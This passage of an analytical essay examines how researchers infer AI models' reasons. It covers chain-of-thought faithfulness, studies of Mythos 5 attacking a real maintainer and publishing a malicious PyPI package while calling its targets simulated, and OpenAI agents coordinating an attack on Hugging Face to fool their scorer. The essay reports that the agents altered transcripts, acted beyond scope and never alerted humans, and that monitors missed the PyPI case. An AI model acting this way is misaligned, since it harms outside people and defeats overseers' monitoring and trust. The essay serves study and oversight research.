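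One of Anthropic's results seems to count against this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 44 per cent less faithful on a harder set of questions than on an easier set, and DeepSeek R1 was 32 per cent less faithful. But a hint makes a hard question easy, since the model no longer has to solve it, so the result doesn't show what a model would leave out without a hint.

The argument gives more reason to trust what a model writes about how it will do something than about why. A person's written multiplication doesn't show what they want the product for. Similarly, a model that is breaking into a network has to keep track of which passwords it has tried, but it doesn't need to write that it cares more about finishing than about whose network it is. A model might also write its notes in a shorthand that people can't follow, and future models may manage longer plans without notes. Smith and colleagues think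 it is sound to use the chain of thought to label the behaviour of current models, but doubt that it will be a complete solution in future. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor.

### Telling a model that its target is real

An incident in July 2026 gave researchers an unusually detailed record of a model's reasons for doing something harmful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had set several models a hacking exercise to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. It had deliberately left them connected to the internet and switched off their developers' filters against hacking. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine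 such runs among the 43 by its own model, Claude Mythos 5. In the worst of them, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

In its chain of thought, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If it attacked because it believed they were characters, correcting that mistake should have stopped it. In August, AISI said it could not be certain what the agent had believed.

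AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), tested this by editing the model's record of its own work. The researchers took the summary of the task so far, from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona", then added up to sixteen clarifications. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. Some copies of the model then continued the task from the edited summary, while a program with no internet access simulated the results of their actions. The researchers asked other copies directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

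This is like telling a guest that the carpet is going to the dump to see whether she puts her shoes back on. The host couldn't be sure that she believed him, but Järviniemi and colleagues used the direct questions to check whether Mythos 5 had registered the news about the maintainer.

It apparently had. With about four clarifications on average, the copies the researchers questioned said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But even with all sixteen clarifications, all 25 copies that continued the task carried on with the attack. The researchers counted preparing an attack as carrying on, so some copies may not have delivered malicious code. When the summary also had a section telling the model not to attack, 3 of 25 copies still carried on.

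The copies of the model that were asked whether attacking would cause harm were not the ones that attacked, so The Indian Express was not quite right to report that the model agreed that it would and then went ahead. A copy that had just written "this would harm a real person" might have stopped.

The researchers conclude that the model's judgements when questioned were inconsistent with what it did. Perhaps the belief that the maintainer was fictional played no part in the attack. Or the question may have made the model consider something it otherwise ignored, like a driver who knows he is near a school but is thinking about being late. Models often attacked without writing anything about real-world harm, which was mentioned in between 11 and 57 per cent of attacking runs, depending on the model.

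The belief may also have changed back. After every turn, Järviniemi and colleagues interrupted the copies that had all sixteen clarifications and asked them again about the maintainer. The further the copies had got with the task, the more often they answered that the maintainer was simulated, although nothing they had seen supported this. So a copy that would have answered correctly at the start may have "believed" something else by the time it acted. In that case the belief did affect what the copy did, but the copy had fitted the belief to its plan when it should have based the plan on the belief.

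The question's wording mattered too. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three of them, Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

### Bad arguments for one conclusion

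Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the arguments Mythos 5 gave when they asked it whether the maintainer was real. In 90 per cent of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was artificial, though many human programmers keep such a file. It sometimes argued that the maintainer couldn't be a stranger because no responsible exercise would depend on attacking one, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. In 12 per cent of its answers, it treated the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation, even though the date was correct.

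Järviniemi and colleagues identified fifteen kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A merely careless reasoner would probably make mistakes in both directions. Less capable Anthropic models used such arguments less often, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them either. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was to finish the task. The pattern is strong evidence of bias, but the researchers may have missed some bad arguments for the opposite conclusion, because the maintainer was in fact real and people notice a bad argument less easily when its conclusion is true.

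In September 2026, Anthropic reached a similar view of another incident. Mythos 5 had been wrongly told in the instructions for a hacking exercise that it had no internet access. During the exercise, the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository of Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. In July, Anthropic had explained that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The company later regretted making such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

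To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated about 1 per cent as real in its chain of thought. This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the copies hadn't read the organisers' instructions, which said there was no internet and so gave the model some reason to suspect that a convincing website was fake.

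The instructions don't explain some of the other results. Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm in 13 per cent of its answers to follow-up questions, but in 27 per cent when the question described the answer as a private note that no operator would read. When it admitted a chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of these cases, and stopped or did less in only 7 per cent. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When the researchers pressed it, it called this figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent. A person who did this would seem to be choosing the belief to suit the action.

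### One line that stopped the upload

Anthropic also edited the record of this incident, adding signs that the internet Mythos 5 had reached was real just before it committed to the malicious package. The share of copies that wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share that went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent. One that went ahead wrote that the package index looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

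In a stronger edit, the researchers added a line of output stating that the address was a live host on the public internet and not a replica. With this edit, no copy uploaded the package by the original route, though 22 per cent looked for a simulated way to do it. So the belief that the target was simulated did have some influence. Mythos 5 seems to have gone ahead as long as the evidence left room for doubt that the target was real.

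One line succeeded here, whereas sixteen clarifications failed in AISI's experiment. Where the information appeared may partly explain the difference. In another test, Anthropic reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came last in the model's context, but only 40 per cent of the time when three more turns of its own activity followed the reminder. AISI put its clarifications in a summary of a long effort to carry out the attack, and the model then had up to fifty turns to continue. But the experiments differed in other ways, and neither organisation tested this explanation directly.

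Nobody has established where the bias came from. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them complete the task. Anthropic searched its training records and found examples of biased reasoning, but these did not become more frequent as training went on. The company could not identify a single cause.

The bias makes it harder to detect a model's misbehavior by reading its reasoning. Anthropic tested monitoring programs that check the chain of thought for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident. The programs treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true, and so classified its actions as harmless.

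### Reasons for holding back

The chain of thought was still useful in these investigations. Järviniemi and colleagues say they couldn't have understood the incident without it, and another of their experiments shows why. They put eight models into a hundred simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 in 1 per cent.

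When Opus 5 held back, it mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 mostly wrote about practical obstacles. In one run, Mythos 5 couldn't get an email account or pass GitHub's test for blocking automated sign-ups. An observer who saw only that the models hadn't attacked would have given them all the same credit for restraint. Their stated reasons lead to different predictions, since a model held back only by a sign-up form should attack more often when the form is gone. Researchers could check this by making the exercise easier.

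Some stated reasons were harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89 per cent of its runs that somebody had fabricated the results of its actions. That belief may well have influenced its behaviour, so the 32 per cent may not show what it would do on the real internet. Other models suspected that their conduct was being tested. Newer Anthropic models attacked less than Mythos 5 but suspected this far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models behaved better because they had better values or because they thought someone was checking.

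### Models that describe their own training

A model can accurately explain itself only if it has some information about its own workings. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models have such information. He found a pattern of internal activity associated with a particular concept, added it to a model that was working on something else, and asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. Sometimes the model reported one and named the concept, but more often it failed. Naming the concept is weak evidence by itself, because the added pattern makes the model more likely to produce that word anyway. The evidence is stronger when the model reports that something is odd before it has written anything that would reveal the concept.

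Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether models can describe a change in their general disposition. They used an earlier finding that further training a well-behaved model on wrong trivia answers, or on code with security flaws, can lead it to give hateful or dangerous answers on unrelated subjects.

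Vaugrante and colleagues produced this effect in three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse it. At each stage, they gave the models 320 provocative prompts, collected ten replies to each, and scored the worst one. Without showing the models any of their own replies, they also asked what the models would prefer to do in various situations and whether they were, for example, harmless or harmful. Scores run from 0 to 1, with 1 the most harmful, and the original models averaged below 0.1 on all three measures.

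| Average score | After wrong trivia | After correct trivia | After insecure code | After secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of replies | .71 | .43 | .39 | .24 |
| Harmful preferences | .92 | .09 | .19 | .05 |
| Harmfulness by the model's own account | .62 | .14 | .36 | .23 |

The models' descriptions of themselves tracked their behaviour, with a rank correlation of .79 across the fifteen versions. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that developers can learn something about a model's safety by asking it.

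But the trivia models had learned to answer questions wrongly. A harmless model with this habit might call itself harmful for the same reason that it gives the wrong capital of France. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models trained on insecure code also rated themselves as more harmful, and they hadn't practised giving false answers. The training may also have made the models write like villains, who often say in stories that they are villains. The description would then be accurate, but it would come from playing the part consistently rather than from the model examining itself.

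The results were less encouraging after the corrective training, when the trivia models rated their own harmfulness at .14 on average but their replies still scored .43. The largest model had mostly recovered, but the two smaller ones had not, and anyone who relied on their self-ratings would have thought them much safer than they were. The gap may partly reflect the scoring, because the researchers counted only the worst reply. A model that gives one vicious reply in ten would get a high harmfulness score, even though it isn't necessarily wrong to call itself mostly harmless.

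These experiments concern what a model is generally like or what is happening inside it at a given moment. A model could do well on both kinds and still be wrong about why it chose Birch. Similarly, people can know that they are anxious but be unable to say what made them leave a party early.

### Looking at the activations

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The advantage of this method is that it doesn't depend on what the model reports about itself. Anthropic used two tools to study the activations of Mythos 5 during the PyPI incident. One, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a paragraph of English. The other, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come just before a given word. Together they provided weak evidence that what Mythos 5 wrote was sometimes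 inconsistent with, or more confident than, its internal state.

The autoencoder's output is sometimes made up, and the template lens only scores single words. Anthropic takes a finding more seriously when the two tools agree. It still trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

Even if the tools agree that something related to "real" was active just before Mythos 5 uploaded the package, the model may have represented the package index as real, considered that possibility and rejected it, or only compared the site with what a real one would look like. To decide between these readings, researchers would have to find out when else the same activity occurs and whether changing it changes what the model does. The map that Arghal and colleagues found inside their model, for example, may have had no effect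 on its moves.

The difficulty is greater for more complicated states such as an intention to deceive. To check that a detector responds to deception, researchers need examples in which they already know that a model is deceiving someone, and Smith and colleagues argue that there are too few of these. They mention a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice. A detector might learn to pick out those answers perfectly, but the model is probably reacting to the name without trying to make Alice believe anything. Such a detector might miss a model that was trying to mislead her.

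The test that Smith and colleagues suggest for the whining dog would help here too. Researchers could tell the model that Alice has the answer sheet in front of her. If the model still gives her the wrong answer, it is probably not trying to fool her, whatever the detector's output.

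## A test case: why AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to communicate with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent has to break into a particular program, retrieve a hidden piece of data and submit it as its answer.

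Hugging Face was not part of the test. Nobody had planted a goal in these agents, so an explanation of why they attacked it could not be checked against a known answer.

### Stealing the answers or studying the scorer

OpenAI (2026) offered the first explanation on 21 July, when it disclosed that its models were responsible. It described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and said they had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the models had correctly guessed where the solutions were. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* also described the goal as stealing the solutions.

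Five weeks later, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer was the program that would automatically mark the agents’ answers. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

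Their best evidence is that the agents could already produce the answers. Within hours of the first message, one agent suggested a way to work out the answer to any task in the test, and another confirmed to the rest that it worked. But the agents had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also read the record of their actions. They expected it to disqualify any agent that got the answer in an unintended way. Agents that had already seen their answer called themselves "poisoned", because they thought the scorer would find it in their records and fail them.

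The agents were wrong about this. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer didn't read the records, and the agents could have got full marks just by handing in their answers. An observer who knew this, and assumed that the agents knew it too, would find the attack very hard to understand, because it makes sense only if the agents believed the scorer would check the records.

The agents' behaviour before the attack supports the same interpretation. By 10 July most of their messages were about ways to deceive the scorer. Some agents even risked failing their own task to find out more about the scorer. This is better evidence than a statement of interest, because they were otherwise trying hard to succeed at the task.

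OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published the same day and drawing partly on the investigation, still says that the agents tried to find or steal solutions.

### How three people read seventy thousand messages

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Many transcripts were too long to read in that time, so the investigators used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search them for particular kinds of behaviour and pick out passages for people to check.

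The investigators used simple text patterns to sort the messages into questions, results, shared information and attempts to coordinate. They then used a model to assign each message to a project, based on what the sender and readers were doing at the time. Many messages were nearly unintelligible out of context. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

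On their second visit, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. When they tried to trace messages to their senders, they found that most of the agents involved in the attack were missing from the set. OpenAI then supplied a much larger one. In a random sample of 100 messages, they could now trace 93 to the exact action that had sent them. They could therefore be fairly confident that they weren't judging hundreds of agents by a few conspicuous ones.

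They had a model list the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked. An agent could have several motives. The table leaves out one technical reason, which the model found in 25 agents.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions, or records of other attempts at such tasks | 89 |
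| To obtain resources or access that the agents could share | 66 |
| To explore and see what turned up | 44 |
| Because another agent had assigned the work, or as part of a division of labour | 25 |
| To help peers or the group | 21 |

The model also judged each agent's main reason. It chose the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

These figures are weaker evidence for the investigators' conclusion than the evidence about the answers. The first two reasons are almost equally common, and Wijk and colleagues say it was often unclear which of them an agent had. For example, an agent looking for records of other attempts might hope to copy a solution or to see how the scorer had treated it. The investigators also had no time to check the classifications carefully. And the 97 agents were not independent of one another. Nearly all the agents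 in the attack were copies of one model, and by then they had been reading each other's messages about the scorer for up to two and a half days, so some may have repeated the group's reason without having much of one themselves.

One agent that became an important coordinator of the attack doesn't fit the main finding very well. It wrote that it might find earlier agents' hidden records of its own task, and that even failed attempts could contain new ideas. Wijk and colleagues say that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

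### Knowing it was out of bounds

The agents didn't think attacking Hugging Face was part of the test. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and went on, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This differs from the Mythos 5 incidents, in which the model maintained that its targets were simulated.

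Such scruples rarely changed what the agents did. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined it. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out, and another limited what it would do. When an agent asked the group whether it could email a real researcher for access to some data, another vetoed this as manipulation, and the first dropped the idea. Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was going on, but none did. The finding that agents often recognised the attack as out of bounds comes from a search of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it can't show how many of the 700 did.

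Wijk and colleagues also describe a general inclination to help peers. In the table, this is the least common reason for joining, but the agents' other behavior is better evidence for it. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some took part in experiments that could end their own runs. In one paraphrased passage, an agent writes that it won't see the results of its work but that doing it would be altruistic.

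Some of this is less generous than it looks. An agent that believed it was poisoned had little to lose, and one wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Other agents had also sent that agent requests and assignments, which it may have taken for instructions.

OpenAI attributes the cooperation to the models' training. It had trained them to work with other agents through an official tool, and in rare cases during training they also learned to use improvised channels. In Schutz's terms this is a because motive, and it is compatible with an agent wanting to help, just as a person brought up to share may still share in order to help somebody. But OpenAI's explanation leaves open whether "this will help my peers" describes an aim that guided the agent or is a phrase that came to accompany a habit.

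### "OH MY GOD!"

When one agent discovered the messages, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board … We've found other agents!" If a person wrote this in a diary, we would understand that she was thrilled and had probably been lonely.

An observer can safely say that the agent treated the discovery as important. We would expect an agent that did so to drop what it was doing and start using the board, and agents that found the board did begin posting almost at once. Wijk and colleagues also measured importance without relying on capital letters, by having a model rate from 1 to 5 how much each message that an agent read and reacted to had changed what the agent did.

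The reason for the agent's excitement is less clear. It might have been pleased to have company or to get help with an impossible task. Wijk and colleagues quote similar outbursts about technical successes, such as "BOOM! It works", which suggests that the model writes this way whenever it makes progress. Another agent that found the board reasoned that the others might already have solved its problem. The agent was therefore more likely excited about getting help, though the evidence is a few quotations that the investigators chose from a huge record.

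We can't tell from the exclamation whether the agent felt anything. The model learned to write from people, who write "Oh my God" when something astonishes them, so we would expect the phrase here with or without a feeling behind it.

Readers of the investigation often can't see what the agent exclaimed. OpenAI allowed the investigators to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, and they paraphrased the others. Several of the paraphrases include the word "Excitement" in brackets, presumably where the agent had exclaimed, so readers get someone else's interpretation of the outburst instead of its wording.

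### What could have distorted the findings

OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. I expect such pressures to soften criticism of the company more than to change the reported motive from answers to scoring, and the published finding contradicts what OpenAI had said.

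GPT-5.6 Sol was an odd choice of analyst, since copies of it made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, but the investigators had little alternative given the amount of material. They caught it making mistakes, including inventing differences between two sets of transcripts, and could not rule out that it had lied to them. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case an agent had described something harmful in innocent terms, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Collingwood wanted the historian to criticise a thought while re-thinking it, and the model often left out the criticism. This sympathy for the agents probably matters most for the claims about altruism and deception. It gives less reason to doubt the finding about motive, because wanting to fool a scorer is hardly more flattering than wanting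 to steal answers.

The agents had also altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts to misrepresent what an agent had done. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they may have missed subtler alterations. The agents wanted to deceive the scorer, but a search found no plans to falsify their written reasoning. They seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't read it, so they had less reason to disguise their motives in it. That makes the reasoning better evidence than a statement prepared for an examiner, though it may still not reflect the agents' actual reasons.

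### Testing the two explanations

The claim that the agents wanted the answers easily passes Weber's test of meaning, because it is easy to understand why an exam candidate would steal them. It does much worse on his causal test, because agents that only wanted answers should have submitted them and stopped once they could produce them.

A defender of this explanation could say that the agents wanted worked solutions. A pupil who knows the answer may still want to copy somebody's working if he expects the teacher to ask for it. That would account for many of the 89 agents looking for solutions or records. But many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, and an impossible task has no proper working to copy. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 22 per cent that no model had ever solved.

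Wanting to understand the scorer makes sense as a motive once we know about the check the agents imagined. The risks they took to learn about the scorer are also some evidence that this motive caused their actions. Activity fell when the attack turned up nothing useful for deceiving the scorer, as we would expect if this was their motive, but many agents had stopped running at about the same time for unknown reasons, so the fall is only weak evidence.

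Researchers could separate the two explanations by repeating the test on a simulated network and varying what the agents have reason to believe the company holds. In half the runs, the company would appear to hold worked solutions but nothing about scoring. In the other half, it would appear to hold the scorer's program but no solutions. If the agents mainly want solutions, more should attack in the first set of runs, and if they mainly want to understand the scorer, more should attack in the second. If they attack equally often in both, they may be joining in with other agents, which researchers could check by running some agents with no messages from others.

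Telling the agents that only the answer counts would not show which explanation is right. An agent that believed this would no longer need a worked solution or any information about the scorer, so both explanations predict that it would stop.

METR had asked for outside investigators to be able to run the models and reproduce such behaviour, according to The Decoder. Wijk and colleagues couldn't question the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Controlled repetitions are possible in principle. Since the incident, OpenAI has built a test of how often a model breaks into systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and instructions OpenAI uses for its public products. Researchers could run such an experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol, which took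 part in the attack and is still available, but its reasons may have differed from those of the deactivated model.
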